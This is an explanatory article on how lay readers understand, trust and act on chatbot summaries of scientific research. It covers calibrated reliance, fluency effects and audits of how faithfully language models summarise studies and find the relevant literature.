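# Non-experts and chatbot summaries of scientific evidence: understanding, trust and decisions

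## What chatbot summaries of science are, and what calibrated trust means

A chatbot summary of science is a plain-language answer, written by a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to a question about what one or more scientific studies show. The question may be as narrow as what a particular drug trial found or as broad as whether vitamin D prevents colds. Most people who ask are non-experts, meaning people without training in the relevant field, so a cardiologist is a non-expert on climate models. Researchers want to know whether these answers improve readers' understanding and decisions, and whether readers believe them about as often as they should. Most of the evidence concerns health, but the basic concepts apply more broadly, and some of the experiments behind them involved quiz questions and the prices of used cars.

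### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. When the model relies only on its training, it writes a continuation which that training makes likely, and the answer isn't based on any particular document. This often works well for a famous finding that thousands of training texts repeat, but for an obscure study it can produce a plausible result that no one ever obtained.

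Many chatbots also search the web. They send queries to a search engine and add passages from the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links, so the answer depends on which studies the search found. An AI overview, the AI-written answer above a search engine's list of results, works this way. The links are of limited help. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should I Trust This?* that a chatbot's citation can misrepresent its source or lead to one that does not exist.

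The user can also supply the text, by pasting in an abstract or uploading a paper. In *From Complexity to Clarity*, Markowitz (2024) gave 800 abstracts from the journal *PNAS* to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, and asked for a short statement of each paper's significance. Answers based on supplied text are the easiest to check, because the user can compare them with the source. But the model has only what the user gave it, so a summary of an abstract will leave out a weakness that the scientists mention only in the body of the paper.

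Two older forms of summary serve as standards for comparison. One is the systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the research on a question using a method the reviewers fix in advance. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes the best known ones in medicine. These reviews take a lot of work. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* describes an attempt to repeat ten of them, which required information specialists to rerun the database searches and experienced reviewers to screen the articles, extract the data and recalculate the pooled result. A chatbot can answer a question about the research in ten seconds, and its answer looks like the product of this work whether or not anything like these steps took place.

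A plain language summary is a short account of a study or review for readers outside the field. The researchers usually write it themselves. Cochrane has guidelines on how long these summaries should be, how to present statistics, and how to report the quality of the evidence. A casual summary is most likely to leave out the quality of the evidence.

### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Trust is an attitude towards a chatbot, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answer or adopting it as one's own. People often have one without the other. Someone with a rash who faces a long wait to see a doctor may follow a chatbot's advice despite distrusting it, and someone who reports trusting a chatbot on a questionnaire may never act on its answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and concluded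 that questionnaires about trust do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

To find that out, researchers have to set what the reader did against whether the answer was correct, which gives four cases.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The reader rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

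Cases of reliance are hard to count because a reader who agrees with a chatbot may have held the same view already. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement alone can't distinguish this reader from one whose mind the chatbot changed. Researchers therefore usually ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines all four reliance outcomes this way, so overreliance means starting with the right answer, seeing wrong advice and switching to it. This method works for quizzes and diagnoses but is poorly suited to research summaries, because a person who has never heard of a study has no first answer to switch from. Many experiments with lay readers use ratings of trust or tests of belief afterwards instead.

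Underreliance on AI can also be a problem, and may sometimes be the bigger one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them on 1.7 per cent of the occasions when they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they are only loosely comparable, but underreliance was not negligible.

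### Calibration

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how likely the answer is to be correct. To measure calibration, take a set of answers that each come with a stated confidence and sort them into groups by that confidence: all the answers at around 60 per cent, all those at around 70, and so on. In each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are in fact correct, ignoring whether it is over or under. Then average the gaps, giving each group weight in proportion to its size. With *N* answers in all and *n* in a given group:

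calibration error = sum over groups of (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 24 are correct. The 90 per cent group is right 75 per cent of the time, a gap of 15 points. The 60 per cent group is right 60 per cent of the time, so it has no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. The same calculation gives a reader's calibration error if it uses the reader's estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct instead of the chatbot's confidence.

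Calibration error does not measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and a reader gives every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right, the reader's calibration error is zero, but the reader has no idea which answers are wrong.

In the formula, confidence is the chance that the answer is correct, but people don't always understand it that way. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some shared the formula's meaning, but others took a percentage to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a highly confident system had already done the checking.

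### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much discrimination can help. A reader working alone correctly answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions about research findings, and a chatbot correctly answers 80. A reader who always follows the chatbot therefore also gets 80 right.

A reader with some discernment might follow the chatbot 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong, and answer the rest unaided with the usual 60 per cent success. On the 80 questions the chatbot gets right, the reader gets 72 correct by following it and another 4.8 from the 8 answered unaided. On the 20 it gets wrong, the reader gets 10 wrong by following it and 6 of the other 10 right. The total is 82.8 correct answers out of 100.

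If the chatbot gets only 50 right, a reader who always follows it also gets 50, which is worse than ignoring it. A reader with the same selective habits gets 45 + 3 + 15, or 63.

The table also includes a chatbot that gets 95 right, and a reader who follows the chatbot as often overall as the selective reader but chooses at random when to do so.

| Chatbot gets right | Reader alone | Follows blindly | Follows as often, at random | Follows selectively |
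|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 53 | 63 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 76.4 | 82.8 |
| 95 | 60 | 95 | 90.8 | 92.7 |

Blind trust can beat no trust by a wide margin, so simply being more suspicious of unreliable chatbots can leave a reader worse off. The difference between the last two columns is the value of discrimination, which is 10 points with the weak chatbot, 6.4 with the middling one and 1.9 with the strong one. With the strong chatbot, this reader would do better to stop second-guessing. For a reader with these habits, the break-even point is a chatbot that gets about 88 right.

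That holds only if all errors do the same harm. Suppose the strong chatbot's five errors are dangerous, the kind that lead someone to stop a medicine they need, and getting one of those questions wrong does ten times as much harm as getting any other wrong. Blind following then does 50 units of harm. The selective reader makes more errors in total (7.3 against 5), but only 3.5 of them are dangerous, so the harm is 38.8 units. Discrimination therefore matters most where the chatbot is weak or where its errors are very harmful.

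The example may overstate how well readers would do, because it assumes that people working unaided are as accurate on the questions the chatbot gets wrong as on the rest. Those questions may well be harder for people too. Real teams of people and AI often do worse than the selective column. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

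Their own experiment shows why a total score is not enough. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined one assessment from the photographs with another from the specifications. By design, the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while showing them a disagreement had no effect. If the researchers had looked only at how many prices people got right, they could not have told whether people were using better judgement or just following the advice more, since either can raise the score when the advice is good enough.

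### Why non-experts cannot simply check

Lay readers mostly cannot tell which answers to trust by checking them against the research. The philosopher John Hardwig explained why in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Lay people have not done the inquiry that supports a scientific claim, usually lack the training to do it, and may lack the talent. Even with the evidence in front of them, they may be unable to judge how good it is, or to understand it at all. Hardwig could follow a study of how mass media affect voters but was not competent to assess its methods. Having struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubted that any amount of effort would enable him to understand the evidence for relativity.

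Hardwig argued that lay belief can be rational because a lay person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The lay person may know, for example, that the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. Such reasons add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself, but they can make it reasonable to accept. Asking a second expert about the first only adds another expert to rely on. Hardwig held that thinking for oneself, which a long tradition in philosophy treats as the core of rationality, leads to cruder and less reliable beliefs in such matters. Hardwig allowed that a lay person may refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is biased or lying, but otherwise advised deferring. In a footnote, Hardwig added that a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions shouldn't read up a little on the problem and then make a diagnosis.

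Many people use a chatbot to read up a little before deciding. Hardwig argues that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot has run no trials, so it is at best one more link in the chain, and the reader needs grounds for thinking that it accurately passes on what the people at the end found. A chatbot doesn't need expertise to do this, but its accuracy is just as hard for the reader to check as expertise would be. However, Hardwig assumes that a lay person can generally find someone better informed to ask, and people who can't get to a doctor may have to choose between the chatbot and a guess.

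Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig makes lay trust sound blind, and asked what evidence a novice might have for believing one expert over another when they disagree. He separated esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can determine, from exoteric ones, which anybody can check. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, so the novice has to judge the expert rather than the argument. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence for doing so: the experts' performance in argument, agreement from other experts, their credentials and ratings, interests that might bias them, and their track records.

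Several of these are much less useful when the source is a chatbot. Goldman already considered quick, smooth replies a poor sign of expertise, because coached witnesses and skilled debaters can produce them without the knowledge. A chatbot writes smoothly on any subject, whether or not the content is true, so its delivery tells the reader next to nothing. Agreement between chatbots is nearly as unreliable a sign. Goldman argued that extra voices add weight only if they are to some degree independent, and gave the counterexamples of a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that reaches one person from four directions. Chatbots that learned from much the same text are not very independent, so asking a second one is a weak check, though a careful non-expert might well think of it. People do seem to rely on this kind of agreement. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer in *AI, Take the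 Wheel*, the rate at which teams abandoned their own correct answer rose above 10 per cent.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001, only astronomers could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right probably has expertise. But people can't check the answers to many of their questions about health research this way. Someone who takes a statin for ten years and has no heart attack still doesn't know whether the statin prevented one. For such questions, specialists have to establish a chatbot's track record by scoring many of its answers, and that record helps readers only if it reaches them and covers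 the kind of question they are asking.

Not all philosophers think Goldman's project can succeed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but proposes that we stop looking for a way to pick the right expert. Goldman himself reached a mixed verdict and called the position of novices "often daunting".

### Fluency and the easiness effect

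Readers who cannot judge the content may instead judge by processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to like information more, and are readier to think it true, when it is easy to take in. Repeating a statement makes it easier to process and has a similar effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with some 31,000 participants and found that repeated statements do seem truer, though the effect is small, at a little over a third of a standard deviation.

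The corresponding finding about science is the easiness effect: lay readers are more willing to judge a scientific claim without an expert when the text is easy to follow. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster have shown this in a series of experiments. In 2012, they gave non-experts short arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgement of it and felt less need to consult an expert.

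*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment in which 73 German adults read real articles on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Some articles came from popular outlets like the tabloid *Bild*, and others from digests for medical professionals. Participants agreed more with claims supported by a popular article, and after reading one they were less inclined to say they needed an expert.

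*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) describes two possible explanations for the effect. Readers may mistake a simple text for a simple subject, or they may take the ease of reading as a sign that the text is true and that they know the subject. The study also found the effect in animated videos. Its 179 participants rated plain-language versions of research abstracts as more credible than the scientific versions and felt better able to evaluate them. First watching a video that warned about the bias made no difference.

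The effect has limits that matter when applying it to chatbots. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), Scharrer and colleagues found it only when a text supported what readers already believed. Their sample was 43 students, all convinced that people are the main cause of climate change. Difficult text also does not always make readers more cautious. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying even as it makes it harder to understand, because lay people assume that the unfamiliar words fill gaps in the explanation.

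The most serious challenge comes from *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025), which varied the amount of jargon in a text and had 1,192 participants, against 179 in the video study. It could not reproduce the harmful part of the effect, in which easier text leaves readers overconfident. Less jargon did make the text's author seem more honest and well-meaning, and fluency accounted for part of the change in perceived credibility. The safest reading is that easy text fairly dependably increases trust, but whether readers then decide they can do without an expert depends on the text and the setting. None of these experiments used a chatbot, which can also answer follow-up questions and so might either correct or strengthen a reader's false sense of mastery.

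### The argument from access and the argument from misplaced trust

People who welcome chatbot syntheses argue that existing channels serve the public poorly. Even summaries written for lay readers are often too hard. *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research* (2025), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a study of lay summaries in reports from Britain's public funder of health research. None of the summaries matched the average reading age of the UK population. Most papers have no lay summary, and a summary written in advance can't answer a particular patient's question. A chatbot can answer it immediately, at whatever level the reader asks for. Markowitz found that participants understood papers better from GPT-4's summaries than from the journal's own, and adds that experts may be bad at writing for non-experts.

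The opposing argument applies even if chatbots aren't wrong very often, as long as their wrong answers are as easy to read as their right ones. If readers trust answers because they are easy to read, they will trust both kinds about equally, and readers who feel well informed will have less reason to look further. Scharrer and colleagues worried about what readers do next, but they never concluded that science should stay difficult. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, they took care not to deny the importance of informing lay people about science that affects their lives.

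The two arguments are compatible, and much loose debate comes from treating evidence for one as evidence against the other. If the argument from access is right, people who read a chatbot's answer should score higher on tests of what the research found than people who read the original abstract or nothing. These gains should be largest among people who had the most trouble with the original, and people's decisions should improve too. If the argument from misplaced trust is right, readers should rate sound and unsound answers about the same, simpler wording should raise trust whether or not the answer is accurate, and people who receive a wrong answer should end up further from the truth than people who had no chatbot. An experiment in which every summary is accurate can therefore support the argument from access, but it cannot test the argument from misplaced trust, because readers never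 see a wrong answer.

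## Audits of how faithfully chatbots summarise a single study

How much either argument matters depends on how often chatbots get the research wrong and what kinds of errors they make. The simplest test is to give a chatbot one paper, or just its abstract, and compare the summary with the source. Chatbots ought to do best at this task because they don't have to find the right studies first.

In audits of single-study summaries, researchers have looked most closely at overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding for more people or conditions than the study covered. Non-experts can easily miss this error because the summary may read well and contain nothing invented. They would have to check the abstract to see which words the summary left out.

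### How Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA, as well as DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarised full-length medical articles.

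Two coders checked the claims about results in each source and summary for three kinds of wording: generics, the present tense and recommendations to act. A generic is a claim about a whole category with no quantity stated, such as "parental warmth is protective". Tense matters because "the treatment was effective" describes the patients in one study, while "the treatment is effective" describes patients in general. The coders classed a text's conclusion as generalised if it had any of these kinds of wording and restricted if it had none. A model overgeneralised if it turned a restricted abstract into a generalised summary. A third coder recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and agreement was high.

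One abstract reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. The summary omits the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds the word "safe", which is not in the original conclusion.

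Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The much-quoted range of 26 to 73 per cent covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 on the 100 medical abstracts. Of those abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o for a summary, 65 of its summaries had one, a net increase of 45 percentage points. The table gives each model's increase for this request and for one that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

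| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 | 31 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

Claude did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using it because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. With only 100 abstracts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Claude's summaries are faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 cases, compared with 20 for the abstracts, and each version of Claude did worse than the one before. Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tend to overgeneralise more than older ones. This is true of LLaMA, Claude and the GPT models up to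 ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, as did DeepSeek when given a plain request.

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, and raised them for every model that got this request except Claude 3.5. The cause is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they admit that the analogy is untested. It is easier to explain why the request didn't help. "Dulaglutide is effective" isn't plainly inaccurate, so a model told to avoid inaccuracies could still leave out the dose or change the tense. Another prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference.

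To compare the models with human writers, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had also summarised. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more often than the articles did. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. Odds are the number of summaries with a generalisation divided by the number without, so this does not mean that the models generalised five times as often. Both the paper and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* put it roughly that way. If 20 per cent of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, for example, their odds would have been 0.25. Odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 55 per cent of the models' summaries contained one.

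The figure also pools three models with very different ratios. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo in one set-up and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude, the model family that summarised the abstracts most faithfully.

### Whether a broader claim is an error

The *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other doctors, so they set a high standard of caution. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press officers, who have more reason to hype a finding, may overgeneralise more often. The audit also provides little evidence about science outside medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had generalised conclusions, which left the models little to broaden. The researchers tested the newer models only on medical abstracts. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine,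 who runs the company Private AI, called for tests on texts in other languages and for tests of which types of claim are most affected.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Matt Grawitch makes a more basic objection, that the coding can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. He accepts that models drift from the wording of abstracts, but argues that abstracts are deliberately cautious. In the discussion section, scientists interpret their findings, connect them to other work and explain why they matter, often going further than the data strictly support. Readers expect a summary to do some of this too, so what counts as an error depends on what the summary is for.

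Some of the coded examples support this. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded that surgery "is associated with" a lower incidence, and the coders counted this as an overgeneralisation. The change of tense seems unlikely to harm anyone. Summaries that turned a description into a recommendation seem more likely to do harm, but they were rare. In the tests of the four older models, no set of 200 summaries had more than 10 of them.

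The dulaglutide summary is harder to excuse, because a patient deciding whether to take a drug for years would want to know that the trial's results cover only 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee answer objections like Grawitch's by arguing that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get claims no broader than the text's. This is a good answer when the reader is a non-expert, who can't tell the scientists' inferences from the chatbot's. But 26 to 73 per cent is how often the wording became broader, and the share of summaries that would mislead a patient is probably lower.

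Abstracts are also an imperfect standard because they can overstate the findings themselves. Medical researchers use "spin" to mean wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. A summary that faithfully repeated an abstract's spin would pass Peters and Chin-Yee's audit. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), language models judged trial abstracts with and without spin, and the spin swayed their judgements more than those of human experts.

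### Models from 2026

Peters and Chin-Yee finished collecting summaries in March 2025. Grawitch later used their three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, and the models did not reliably broaden its claims. A test on one paper is weak evidence, but larger tests of recent models have also had mixed results.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured a closely related error, a change in how certain a finding sounds. They asked models to rewrite 397 single-sentence findings as *The New York Times* might report them, then used another model to judge which version of each sounded more certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 50 per cent of the findings and lowered it for 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 32 per cent and lowered it for 24 per cent, while GPT-5.4 raised it for 15 per cent and lowered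 it for 31 per cent. Real news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24 per cent of cases, though the journalists had not been given the same instructions.

These figures are rough because people agreed only weakly on which of two sentences sounded more certain, although the judging model matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did. Belem and colleagues also ran a test on 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what a chatbot user would ask for. Across five models, between 15 and 25 per cent of the claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. They treat this as preliminary because they have not validated the judge against people on whole documents.

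Peters and Chin-Yee found far less overgeneralisation at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, and recommended it for high-stakes work. But Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased distortion, mostly towards greater certainty. In their tests, instructions to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced distortion a little rather than increasing it. When the model was explicitly told to preserve the level of certainty, increases no longer outnumbered decreases, but about 40 per cent of the rewrites still changed the certainty. A user who wants a faithful summary is probably better off naming what should stay the same than asking for accuracy in general.

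The tendency may have reversed in some of the newest models. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38 per cent of the claims and retracted a further 8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent and retracted almost none. When the researchers asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, GPT-6-astra retracted claims just as often.

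Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected claims or explanations that the authors had overstated, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The model made neither kind of change when asked only to polish the paragraph. These results show that the direction of the error depends heavily on the model and the request. But revising a paper for its author is very different from explaining it to a patient, so the newest chatbots may still overgeneralise in ordinary summaries.

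### How chatbots interpret generics

Models may broaden findings because they treat generics as a stronger and safer way to state a finding than scientists do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this by showing one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in those two fields. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of the 18 conclusions had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk..."), a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generic versions differed from laypeople's.

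| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople therefore read more into a generic than the relevant scientists did, and the chatbots read more into it still. Judging by their ratings, the past tense also narrowed the claim less for chatbots than for laypeople. A model that treats "was effective" and "is effective" as nearly equivalent, and rates the generic as highly credible, may be more likely to swap one for the other. When the researchers asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for the human participants, most of whom preferred "this study suggests". One reason it gave was that the generic is "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use".

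The explanation is plausible but far from proven. DeepSeek also gave generics high ratings, yet it usually chose "this study suggests", as people did, so a model's ratings don't reliably predict how it will write. Nor were the ratings always mistaken. A model that has processed a large literature on statins may be right to treat a claim about them as general, and DeepSeek often cited related findings to support its ratings. Peters and Chin-Yee had suggested another, compatible cause. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and the raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful.

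The study also weakens the case for one of Peters and Chin-Yee's proposed remedies, that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense. Laypeople applied past-tense findings much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a summary can keep the original tense and still leave a non-expert with too broad an idea of the result.

### Audits that favour chatbots

In other audits, chatbots appear to do as well as human writers, or better. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write plain language summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent Cochrane reviews. Assessors rated these and the 18 published summaries in random order, without knowing who had written them. Both sets covered the same reviews, which makes the comparison fair in one important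 respect.

ChatGPT-4o's summaries got median scores of 9 out of 10 for information and 10 for readability, while the human summaries got 8 for both. Assessors thought 64 per cent of ChatGPT-4o's summaries were good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36 per cent of the human ones. They also thought 64 per cent of ChatGPT-4o's summaries described the limitations of the evidence adequately, compared with 36 per cent of the human ones.

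The prompt may explain much of why the summaries scored well for information and readability. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based it on Cochrane's guidance and revised it repeatedly, after early versions led ChatGPT to hallucinate, omit content or change the meaning. Someone who types "explain this in plain English" doesn't have the benefit of that work. The researchers also didn't know whether the human writers had followed the same guidance. The panel consisted of only eleven laypeople, recruited through personal networks and social media, and two members of a Cochrane editorial group who also co-wrote the study. Most importantly, nobody checked the summaries claim by claim against the reviews, so they could have scored well and still contained a good deal of overgeneralisation, which a layperson would have no way of spotting.

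In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) used five language models to extract thousands of statements from summaries of cancer research and judge whether the source supported each one. Summaries written by models scored 88.9 per cent for faithfulness, compared with 61.6 per cent for plain language summaries written by people. Several of the authors work for the drug company Pfizer or the research software company Digital Science.

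The two figures aren't directly comparable. The models summarised papers on prostate cancer, while the human summaries came from a different collection and covered other cancer papers. The 88.9 per cent also covers only the models' technical summaries, which can stay close to the wording of the abstract. The models also wrote plain-language summaries, which have to paraphrase and explain. *Faithful by Design* (2026), an audit of clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that unsupported claims were the most serious problem overall and slightly worse in the versions for patients. In the oncology study, all five models that judged the summaries were among the ten that had written them.

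The biggest problem is that the judges saw only the title and abstract of each paper and marked any statement not found there as unfaithful, even if it was true. A human writer who explained what the prostate does, or added a relevant detail from the body of the paper, would lose marks. Stenzl and colleagues think such added context probably explains the low human score.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For science news articles, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the checkers used only the source. Their scores recovered when the checkers could also consult outside evidence. Across all five collections, which also included legal texts and long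 documents, human summaries scored higher for faithfulness and information, but readers found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. *ReLay* (2026) uses a fairer method, checking restatements of the findings against the abstract and added explanations against the wider medical literature.

Even a well-designed check of this kind might miss overgeneralisation. A judge could reasonably decide that the dulaglutide abstract supports the statement that the drug improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary can therefore score close to 100 per cent for faithfulness while leaving out the dose, the comparison and the length of the trial, all of which a patient may need.

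## Audits of how chatbots answer from a whole body of research

People usually ask chatbots about research without supplying a paper. They might ask whether weight-loss medicines help people with high blood pressure. To answer, the chatbot has to do a quick version of a systematic review, which leaves more room for error than summarising one abstract.

The chatbot first has to find the relevant studies, and it may miss many of them. It then has to weigh them. A trial of 5,000 people should usually count for more than a trial of 50, but not if the researchers lost track of half the patients. Next it has to state a conclusion, and it can overgeneralise as it does with a single study. Finally, it has to cite support. A citation can point to a study that doesn't exist, a real study that doesn't back up the sentence, or an unreliable page.

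Most audits test a single step in how a chatbot produces an answer, so their failure rates don't measure how often its answers are wrong. A chatbot that finds only one of ten relevant trials can still answer correctly if that trial was by far the largest, or if the model learned the accepted view in training. It can also find all ten and misread them.

### Finding the studies

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of the search step. In July 2026 the team put 20 questions from new Cochrane reviews to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the ordinary chat window with web search available. The reviews all came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

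Each question had three versions, which differed only in whether the user introduced themselves as a patient, a clinician, or a researcher who works on evidence reviews. The team ran every version four times on each chatbot, for 720 answers in total. In every prompt, they asked for individual primary studies, told the chatbot not to use systematic reviews, and requested a list of the studies at the end. Recall was the share of the studies in the Cochrane review that appeared in the chatbot's answer.

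Mean recall was 39.2 per cent, but it varied widely between answers and between chatbots. The last column of the table shows how similar the lists were when the team repeated a question. Each value is the number of Cochrane studies that two answers had in common, divided by the number that appeared in either answer, so 1 would mean identical lists.

| Chatbot | Recall | Studies per answer | Share of those in the Cochrane review | Similarity of repeated answers |
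|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% | 15.8 | 64.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 12.3 | 52.3% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 3.9 | 69.0% | 0.56 |

Much of the difference in recall comes from the length of the lists. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so Gemini's lists of about four could not have covered much of a typical review. But of the three chatbots, Gemini's listed studies were the most likely to be ones the Cochrane reviewers had chosen. Studies outside the reviews weren't necessarily mistakes, because the prompts were broader than the reviewers' criteria.

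Recall was 36.1 per cent when the user claimed to be a patient, 38.6 per cent for a clinician and 42.8 per cent for a researcher. These differences are small compared with those between chatbots, but patients got the lowest recall and are the least able to notice what is missing. Only the opening of the prompt changed. Real patients word the whole question differently, and few would think to ask for primary studies, so the difference in practice could well be larger.

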